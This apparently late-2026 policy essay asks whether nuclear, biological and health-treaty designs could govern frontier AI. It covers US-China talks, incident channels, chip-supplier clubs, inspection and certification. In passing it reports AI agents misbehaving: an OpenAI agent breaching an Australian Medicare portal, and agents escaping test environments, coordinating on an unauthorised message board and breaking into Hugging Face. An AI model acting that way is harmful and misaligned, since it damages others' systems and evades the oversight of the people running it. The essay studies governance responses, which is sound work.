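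Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they depend on the test text and on how a model divides words into fragments. OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code, and Anthropic used different data and units, so OpenAI's 0.761 and Anthropic's 0.237 for their latest released models do not show which is better. Mowshowitz still finds the figures useful for following one company's progress over time. A treaty would need a common test, which outsiders would have to run on models the companies have not released.

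Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He relies on evaluators who work inside the companies to check the results. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises such evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment.

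For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal information and let them publish their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's conclusions on trust, much as governments take the IAEA's yearly conclusions about each country. The IAEA has a treaty right to inspect, however, while METR needed Anthropic's consent.

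## The politics of an AI agreement in 2026

METR was able to look inside Anthropic because Anthropic allowed it. Governments would have to create a legal right of entry for inspectors, and the two that matter most are the United States and China, whose companies train most of the frontier models. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they did not agree to any limits or inspections.

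### Alarm without a catastrophe

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

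Like Chernobyl, the breach began in one country and reached another, whose government heard about it late. Diplomats could therefore easily name the missing rule, a duty to warn. But the breach did little harm, and the crackdown Australia is planning is national. By Birkland's definition, the breach was a weak focusing event, since it mainly showed that worse was possible.

The public argument grew in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention afterwards. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics grew for weeks before President Trump and President Xi met in Washington late that month.

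Polls had already found public concern about AI. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI, while 16% were more excited. Americans were among the most concerned, at 50%, and South Koreans the least, at 16%. A Gallup poll that year found that 80% of Americans wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed AI development. Pew did not survey China, but in a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos polled online, so its Chinese respondents were mostly urban and better educated.

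The two publics therefore start from different positions, and neither seems to have pushed its leaders very far. On 14 September, for example, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 24 September he said of AI policy that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China.

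On 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told the other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed strong regulation of AI. His tone has softened since September, but it is hard to point to anything he wants now that he did not want before.

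The current situation with AI differs from the Cuban missile crisis mainly in that the crisis made two leaders fear the same war at the same moment. SARS led governments to act because it threatened their economies. No AI incident so far has done comparable economic damage, though cyberattacks might yet do so.

Some of the alarm may still have reached officials. Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI alert system to China six days after the "hoax" remark. The September debate may have led him to act sooner, and so may the summit, since governments like to have something to announce when leaders meet.

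### A channel for warnings

Bessent made his proposal to Chinese trade negotiators in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. It left out export controls on chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Securities Times' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). It was the first only within the trade talks, since American and Chinese diplomats had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but held no second round.

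When the summit ended, both governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their texts differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

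Both texts leave larger gaps. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would call for a warning or what each side would have to tell the other. Eight weeks later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The 1963 hotline agreement, by comparison, named the cable route and the machines at each end.

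Opinions differ on how much this matters. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized". He was thinking partly of the two militaries, which also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for making talks routine before a crisis. The history of the health regulations supports this view, since the alert network that WHO built in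 quiet years was ready when SARS came.

A bigger problem is that a government can pass on only what it knows. Companies run the models, and Australia waited about three months to hear of a breach of its own portal. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of promptly telling its government about an accident, and the government, once told, has a 50% chance of telling its rival. The rival then hears in time in only a quarter of cases, however good the communication line between the two governments is. Like a government with an outbreak, a government with an AI accident also has reasons to stay silent, because a warning may reveal how capable its models are and how badly a company controls them.

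It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate session. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen nine days later, and Washington may count that conversation as the exchange. When Bessent listed the trip's achievements on television afterwards, he named an understanding about AI in war. The published account of the interview mentions neither test methods nor rules for alerts.

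### The Shenzhen understanding

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and to "major" military actions and operations at another. The second version would leave room for a drone that picks its own target in a small engagement. Without an agreed text, nobody outside the meeting can tell which version the presidents meant.

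In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. China had resisted saying so publicly until then, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding extends that principle to conventional war.

Leaders still give up little by making this promise, because no president or general is eager to let a machine decide to start a war. The BWC is an uncomfortable precedent. Governments could sign it without inspectors partly because many of them thought biological weapons were of little use. There is also no obvious way to check whether countries keep the promise. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether the officer who approved an attack thought about it or just clicked on a machine's recommendation.

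Washington and Beijing are also willing to say things to each other that they will not sign alongside other countries. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China declined. Nine months later they were apparently ready to agree on something similar between themselves, much as the United States and the Soviet Union settled the main terms of the NPT in private in the 1960s.

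### Shared danger, separate remedies

Some officials now talk about AI in terms that recall the mutual vulnerability of the Cold War. Bessent has said that the U.S.-China dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi asked in Shenzhen for cooperation on AI security risks and for keeping the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. Both governments had signed a stronger statement in November 2023, when they and 26 other countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but set no limits on them.

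Two dangers point towards different policies. A company or government could lose control of its own AI system, which could then harm everybody. An agreement to slow down would help with that. A rival could also use AI as a weapon, and a government that fears this may decide to race. Bessent evidently takes the second danger more seriously. He told the same television interviewer that American companies had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

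He also thinks the lead is large, at least in chips, where he said the Chinese were "probably many years behind". General Groves was just as confident in 1948, when he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb the next year. Bessent may well be right about chips, because they are extremely hard to make. But Chinese models are already good enough to worry him. A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept a limit that it would reach first.

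A common limit would hold China back less than the United States, which is ahead, and might stop the gap from growing. Xi may be willing to talk about safety for that reason, out of real concern, or both. The Soviet Union's early proposals to ban the bomb were ambiguous in the same way, because in 1946 it had no bombs to give up.

Trump and Xi have better personal relations than the disputes between their countries would suggest. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But they agree most easily on soybeans and tariffs. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who said that both sides might prefer something easy that shows results, and that farm sales would help Trump at home after the Republicans'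 losses in the midterm elections.

Under Vaynman's theory, upheaval of this kind makes agreements more likely. But both leaders are still in office, and neither has an obvious reason to revise their opinion of the other. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so a statement or memorandum is more realistic, though the next president could drop it.

### Chips as a bargaining counter

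Chips are what the United States could most easily offer China in return for limits on AI, and it has already used them in trade talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* recounts that in the months before the May summit, the United States eased controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its own controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. It also credits the summit with starting to build institutions to deal with mutual vulnerabilities. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* is less positive. It calls the new trade and investment boards "a management device" and observes that they seem to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls.

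An offer of chips can satisfy *V* − *W* > *C* only if China wants the chips and can't get them, or a good substitute, elsewhere. Bessent described the H200 as the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and said there had been few Chinese orders for it because China was trying to build its own supply. If so, *W* is rising. India was in a similar position once it had found another supplier of reactor fuel for Tarapur.

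On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened controls again and extended them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy added to the friction that week. Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also disagreed over the restrictions, though Bessent played this down.

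The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about it on 16 November, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to dividing the field by ideology and to "closed and exclusive small circles", as China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reports. French diplomats had a similar concern in 1974, when they feared that poorer countries would see the nuclear exporters as a cartel. A supplier group can slow a rival, but it can also lead to an inspection system if the suppliers make sales conditional on inspections. So far the Americans have used theirs only to slow China. Nobody on either side has publicly offered chips in exchange for a limit on training or for access to data centres.

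### Companies that own the technology

In 1945 the American government owned the bomb, the plants that made it and the patents, and in 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of fissile material in the United States. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee could propose giving dangerous plants to an international authority because the state owned them. No American president could make that offer about AI unless the government first took the models and data centres from private companies or Congress passed a law to regulate them.

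Ownership gives companies a say over any agreement, and they have reasons both to support and to oppose one. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, so it may welcome a rule that binds everyone, as nuclear exporters did after losing orders to less careful competitors. That may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic are openly discussing common limits, even though they disagree about how to measure them. American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree privately to hold back a product, which gives them another reason to want the government involved.

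Sceptics have good reasons too. A leading company can favour limits that mainly hold back its competitors. Jacob Coxon judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it slows down when needed. Chip companies have a more obvious interest, since limits on computing power would limit their sales.

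The best precedent for companies sponsoring an agreement is the Chemical Weapons Convention. American chemical firms lobbied the Senate for it to protect their trade in ordinary chemicals, and poison gas was not part of their business. AI companies would be asking for limits on their main product, so their support is more surprising. I expect it to weaken when it becomes expensive, for instance if a rival in another country ignores the limits.

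### The United Nations and the smaller states

Most governments have no frontier AI developers in their countries and little influence over those elsewhere. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. The body considered an international agency for AI and decided not to recommend one yet, although the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had spoken favourably of a model like the IAEA in 2023.

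In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two weaker institutions, both limited to non-military uses of AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly assessment that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for all member states. Its first two sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

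In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the panel an overreach. The vote shows wide support for a common source of expertise, but that support did not include the country with the most advanced AI companies. Smaller states have some power of their own, since a few make products essential to the chip supply chain and many can regulate what companies sell on their territory, as Australia now intends to.

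China has proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters probably in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and Xi promoted it to Pacific leaders that autumn. The proposal focuses far more on sharing technology with developing countries than on checking how anyone uses it, so it is closer to Atoms for Peace than to nuclear safeguards. China might hope to draw Washington in by starting without it, as Eisenhower drew in Moscow. But Moscow joined an agency that did not require it to open its plants to inspection, and the current US administration has been leaving international bodies, including WHO.

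### The conditions in December 2026

In the table, a condition is "present" if it already shapes what both Washington and Beijing do, "partly present" if it affects only one of them or only promises that require little, and "absent" if neither government has acted on it. These ratings are judgments, and the one in the first row could change in a day.

| Condition | State | Evidence for | Evidence against |
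|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis that frightens leaders | Partly present | Published incidents; the Medicare breach; the September resignations | Little direct harm so far; Trump still opposes strong rules |
| Regular contact between the great powers | Present | Three summits in 2026 and a fourth due in December | It depends heavily on two men |
| A sense of shared vulnerability | Partly present | The incident channel; the understanding on military decisions | Each government fears the other's AI at least as much as its own |
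| Great-power interest in limits | Absent | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | No official proposal from either side to cap or slow development |
| Something to exchange | Absent | American chips and Chinese minerals already figure in trade talks | Washington kept chips out of the AI talks; China is buying few H200s |
| Something to count | Partly present | Chips, which the United States already licenses for export | No agreed register; falling compute needs |
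| Inspection that spares secrets | Absent | Outside evaluators at some companies, by consent | Armed forces use the same chips; no government has offered access |
| State control of the technology | Partly present | Export controls; some national and state laws | Private companies own the models and data centres |
| Sponsors for a world body | Partly present | China's proposal; the UN panel and dialogue | American opposition to the panel |

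## Which institutional designs could work for AI

Few of the conditions behind the nuclear and health institutions hold for AI, but those institutions did not all need the same ones. Two governments can set up a hotline even if there is nothing for inspectors to count, and exporters can agree on conditions of sale without opening their own plants to inspection. Proposals for AI therefore tend to adapt one part of an old regime. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) base the general case for this on the fact that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü once ran the inspectorate for chemical weapons.

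### The argument from precedent

Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A design worked because certain conditions held.
2. Those conditions, or substitutes that do the same job, hold for AI.
3. The design still works outside the regime it came from.
4. So the design could work for AI.

The causal claim at the start is hard to establish, because nobody can observe how the nuclear age would have gone without the IAEA. Even people who agree that AI needs a different model disagree about how well the agency did. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, call its safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. Others say the agency has already failed. The record supports a view in between, since the agency was much better at exposing false statements than at finding hidden sites.

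Most of the dispute is about whether AI resembles nuclear technology closely enough. Afina and Lewis argue that governments founded the IAEA out of a deep and justified fear of nuclear war, whereas in 2023 there was no hard evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. They add that nuclear materials, unlike software, leave traces that inspectors can find. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, gave a similar reason in October 2026, when he told Lenta.ru that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

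Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) replies to both objections. He expected governments' own tests of new models to supply the missing evidence of danger. Some has since emerged, though more from accidents than from tests. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. There is now more evidence than in 2023, but it has not brought agreement. When the Security Council held its first meeting on the risk of losing control of AI in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

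History also weakens the objection about shared fear. Governments were deeply afraid of the bomb in 1946, yet they failed to agree on how to control it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Eisenhower proposed, succeeded partly because it offered reactors and put off the dispute over inspection. Strict limits on AI may require fear of a catastrophe, but some designs can start without it.

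On software, Belfield answers that the training run is tangible even though the finished model isn't. He expected the largest run of 2030 to take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Steady growth between those two points would put a leading run in 2026 at about 10²⁷ operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that. Belfield concedes that big improvements in algorithms would make his proposals "much less motivating", and such improvements seem to be happening, though his reply still holds for the very largest runs.

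The assumption that an institutional design can work outside its original regime gets too little attention. The IAEA had little to inspect until the NPT obliged states to accept inspectors and exporters made sales conditional on inspections. The Security Council could sometimes punish a breach, and the five recognised nuclear powers did not have to open their own plants. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA without similar arrangements would have as little to inspect as the IAEA did in 1960.

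*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defends the comparison on other grounds. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering early attempts at control, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. It finds that many of them use the history in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. They draw on it for concepts such as deterrence, for warnings such as the Baruch Plan, and for proof that serious people once considered radical proposals.

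That is a good reason to read nuclear history, but it is little help to someone who wants to build an inspectorate. The history can be a useful warning even if none of the old conditions hold, but it can't be a useful blueprint unless at least some of them do. Hatz also included only works that drew lessons from the nuclear case, so her review can't show how many researchers tried the comparison and gave it up.

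Among the critics, Afina and Lewis prefer the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments. AI Frontiers also suggests the FDA, along with the UN agencies for aviation and telecommunications. These precedents need the same test as the IAEA. The FDA can keep a product off the US market because Congress gave it that power, and no world body has anything similar. The climate panel is easier to copy, and the UN's scientific panel on AI already does much the same work.

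### International ownership

In 1946, American planners wanted an international authority to own every dangerous nuclear plant. Their best argument was that inspectors would not have to guess at intentions, because any plant the authority did not own would be a violation. The same argument applies to AI. If governments confined the largest training runs to a joint laboratory, any other cluster of chips above a certain size would be a violation.

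Wasil describes one such plan, the "island" model of Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. An international team would study superintelligence in a single secure facility, and governments would ban that research everywhere else. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has supported a similar plan called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. In Belfield's version, the United States, its allies and their companies would run a pilot project, expand it if it went well, and approach rival states only at the end.

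Under shared ownership, inspectors would still have to find secret projects outside the laboratory. The planners of 1946 could spread nuclear plants among several countries in case the arrangement collapsed, but an AI model is a file, so a member that left could take a complete copy.

Secrecy might fail even without a walkout. Hatz summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the spies who gave Moscow the secrets of the American bomb project. He concludes that a leading AI laboratory with equally tight security would still leak its main ideas, leaving little time for safety work before rivals caught up.

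The political conditions for joint ownership by the United States and China are also missing for now. Private companies own the models, and neither government has offered to share control of them. China would probably see a laboratory led by the United States as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to make an American lead permanent. An alliance laboratory without China is possible, but it would be another competitor in AI development.

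### Inspectors and accounts

Belfield has the most detailed plan for an AI inspectorate, an International AI Agency that would promote the technology and check on it, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. It would grow in stages:

- National AI institutes test new models.
- The institutes share their data and agree on methods.
- Governments turn those methods into common standards at AI summits.
- The agency checks whether companies keep their promises, at first by comparing documents and later by remote monitoring.
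- Inspectors try out visits to the largest data centres, perhaps checking a few randomly chosen racks of chips for tampering.

The slow start is deliberate. Belfield points out that the IAEA took about thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model for inspecting a state's whole nuclear programme.

He doubts that China would join, because of general hostility, American chip controls and fear of spying. An agency of American allies could still test inspection methods and reassure Europeans about American companies. But it would leave out China, the other main developer of frontier models and the one Washington worries about most. The United States has also become less supportive of the institutes the plan relies on, and in June 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from the name of its own.

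Other governments have become keener on oversight. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called on 22 September for compulsory testing of AI before release. They also want UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, so most of the demand for inspection comes from countries with little AI development of their own to inspect.

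Even if every country joined, the agency could only report what it found. Wasil gives the example of Syria, which broke the ban on chemical weapons. The treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked anything harsher in the Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so neither would have much to fear from an adverse report.

For those two governments, START is probably a better model than the IAEA. Each side inspected the other's sites and could close its own if the other refused an inspection. That arrangement needs no world body or neutral judge, but it lasts only as long as both sides want it.

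Another way around the technical problems is to use human auditors. In a recent summary of one of its articles, AI Frontiers says that the two countries "could just give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies", without waiting for new devices to make cheating impossible. This is attractive because there are so few companies, five to ten by Belfield's count. But auditors with that much access would see trade secrets and military work, which governments have refused to allow in other fields. I think allies could set up a shared inspectorate within a few years, but one covering both superpowers would be possible only after their leaders come to want limits.

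### A supplier club

Nuclear exporters could require inspections as a condition of sale because buyers had few other suppliers. Belfield thinks chip suppliers are in an even stronger position. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three.

He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would report who owns each advanced chip, and auditors would check the register at random. Later chips would have security features such as location checks. In the last stage, members would refuse to sell large quantities to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. The agreement would cover only about one chip in 400,000. A buyer also couldn't rely on a stockpile for long, because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next.

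AI Frontiers objects that an export cartel works only if outsiders can't get the product any other way, and that refusing to sell encourages them to make it themselves. China's few orders for the H200 suggest this is happening. Free models that anyone can download make the problem worse, because a government content with slightly older AI has less need for the best chips.

Allies react in the same way. In June 2026 the European AI Forum, a lobby group, protested against an American directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. Its press release, *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), calls for an immediate summit on Europe's technological independence. One press release is weak evidence, but nuclear exporters saw the same reaction when customers they had refused turned to other suppliers or built their own plants.

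The present American controls also don't offer access in exchange for inspection. The nuclear club encouraged inspection by letting countries buy reactors if they accepted safeguards, but China can't buy the best chips on any terms. Belfield notes that his agreement would at least give China a way to earn them. Washington would have to want that, and so far it has tried to keep its lead in chips.

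A chip club therefore looks workable for countries in the middle, such as the Gulf states, which have money and electricity but no chip industry. It would do much less to change China's behavior.

### A hotline and an incident channel

A direct alert channel is the one design that the two leading powers, the United States and China, have already adopted, at least in outline. They were still working out the details in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the channel would cover serious incidents involving either country's models.

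An agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in September 1971 is a more useful guide than the 1963 hotline. It listed the events that called for an immediate message, including any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 the two governments added permanently staffed centres that exchanged routine notices, later including notices of missile launches. An AI agreement could copy both the list and the centres. Its list might include an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and reaches computers abroad, the theft of a frontier model, and an attack that falsely appears to be the other government's work.

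The main objection to a channel between the two governments is that companies may not report events to their own governments in time. Hatz cites a proposal that would help, in which developers decide beforehand which events they must report. A channel would not make models safer, but it should work within these limits because it is cheap and requires no inspections, and because both governments have reason to want it even if they think the danger is small.

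### A duty to notify

The rules on epidemics and nuclear accidents require a government to warn many others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants something similar for AI. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, he asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The 21 countries that signed the September call also want governments to share incident reports.

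AI companies face the same problem as governments with cholera outbreaks, because whoever reports first suffers for it. In the earlier model of an outbreak, a government reports when *L* − *A* < *p* × *H*. For an AI company, *L* is the loss from reporting, including lost customers, lawsuits and help to competitors, *A* is any help the company receives, *p* is the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and *H* is the loss if it does. With the numbers used for the outbreak, a company is better off reporting only if *p* is above 60%. If the law protected companies that reported promptly, cutting *L* from 100 to 50, a chance of 27% would be enough.

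Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report their own unintentional mistakes. The scheme works best for near misses, since a company that had harmed many people could hardly expect the same forgiveness.

Governments can get prompt warning of AI incidents more easily than of disease outbreaks. Australia can learn about an outbreak abroad only from the foreign government, WHO or rumour, because a virus has no owner who can be made to report it. But it can require any company that wants to sell an AI model in Australia to report incidents promptly. The European Union already requires the developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Governments could adopt a common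 form and deadline without waiting for the US federal government to agree.

Declaring an AI emergency would be harder. WHO's director-general can declare one for a disease over a government's objection, because 194 governments accepted that rule. No one has similar authority over AI. The UN's scientific panel comes closest, since it published an account of the OpenAI agents' escape, but governments have told it to inform policy, not prescribe it. A panel that can publish quickly would still raise *p*, as unofficial reports do for outbreaks.

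Notification has the best prospects of these designs beyond the two superpowers. It doesn't require counting chips, exposes few secrets, and is already partly law. But governments will report late and leave things out, as they do with disease outbreaks.

### Access in return for restraint

Atoms for Peace offered reactor technology to countries that accepted checks on how they used it. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, adapts the idea. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out. Another proposal in her review, "NPT+", would limit the most advanced AI to a few countries, set rules on its use, and give other countries a share of the benefits.

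Poorer countries want help getting the processors used for AI. At the Barbados summit, participants asked for regional pools of them, funded by governments, companies and charities. But most of these countries have little to offer rich ones in return, because they could not train a frontier model even if they wanted to. A promise from Barbados not to build one would be worth very little to Washington, unlike West Germany's promise not to build nuclear weapons, which Moscow valued highly. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, many more countries will be able to build one, and a promise made now would then have some value.

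The form of the benefit matters as much as its size. A country that receives chips or a copy of a model can keep them after breaking its promise, just as a company can keep a virus sequence. Computing time on a shared machine is more like reactor fuel, because the supplier can stop providing it. Regional pools with a monitored supply would therefore give suppliers more leverage than gifts of hardware, but they would also make the receiving countries more dependent, which Europeans complained about in June.

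China is another difficulty because its proposed AI organisation would share technology, and China has said little about checks. If a country can get help from China without conditions, it has less reason to accept American ones, much as India could ignore American terms once France agreed to supply Tarapur. Offering help in exchange for accepting conditions could work for countries in the middle if the two powers kept to similar terms, but at present they compete for the same customers.

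Governments would also be wise not to make every part of an AI agreement depend on the others. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a package that includes a common way of testing frontier models and a plan for wider access to AI. Packages give every side something, but the Pandemic Agreement has been stalled since May 2025 because governments decided it could not proceed until they had agreed on its hardest part.

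### A ban without verification

Nearly every state has joined the BWC, although it has no inspectors. Supporters of bans on particular uses of AI could take some comfort from that. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which scientists and public figures launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, but governments will miss that deadline.

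Whether an unverified ban holds depends mainly on how much a government would gain by breaking it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needs no detection if the forbidden weapon is worth little more than the deal. Letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons probably meets that condition, because leaders want to keep that decision, so a ban on it might well last without inspectors. Guterres also wants a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets. Governments would be much more tempted to break that one, because such weapons keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to their operators.

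A ban on building AI beyond a certain level would be the worst candidate. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to cheat, and a government that complied would fall behind without knowing it. The Soviet Union ran a germ weapons programme for nearly two decades under the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but had no inspection system. Outsiders eventually learned the programme's size from defectors. AI companies have many employees who could speak up, which is a reason to protect whistleblowers, but whistleblowing can't replace inspection.

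### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would judge whether a country regulates its AI companies properly, but would not inspect the companies. Members could refuse to import products made with AI from a country that failed, or refuse to sell it chips. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each state's aviation authority and leaves that authority to oversee the airlines. The United States also makes its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities. When it downgraded India in January 2014, Indian airlines could not add flights to America until the rating was restored in April 2015.

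The other model comes from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, reviews countries' laws and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious gaps. Banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. In 2021 the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a listing cut the flow of foreign money into a country by 7.6% of its national income on average.

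Certification avoids much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy because reviewers read laws, interview regulators and look at how cases ended, and don't need to enter a data centre. Belfield sees it as different only in degree from the agency he proposes, and the two could be combined, with reviewers judging governments first and inspectors visiting sites later. AI Frontiers, which rejects the nuclear comparison, also names the aviation body as a good model, so this design has support on both sides of the argument over that comparison.

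The Task Force is weak against powerful countries. In 2016 it found that the United States did badly on revealing who owns companies, but it never put the country on its grey list. Countries can also pass good laws and not apply them. An AI version would probably raise standards in the many countries that want foreign investment and chips, but few governments would dare to give the United States or China a failing assessment.

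### What could be ready in time

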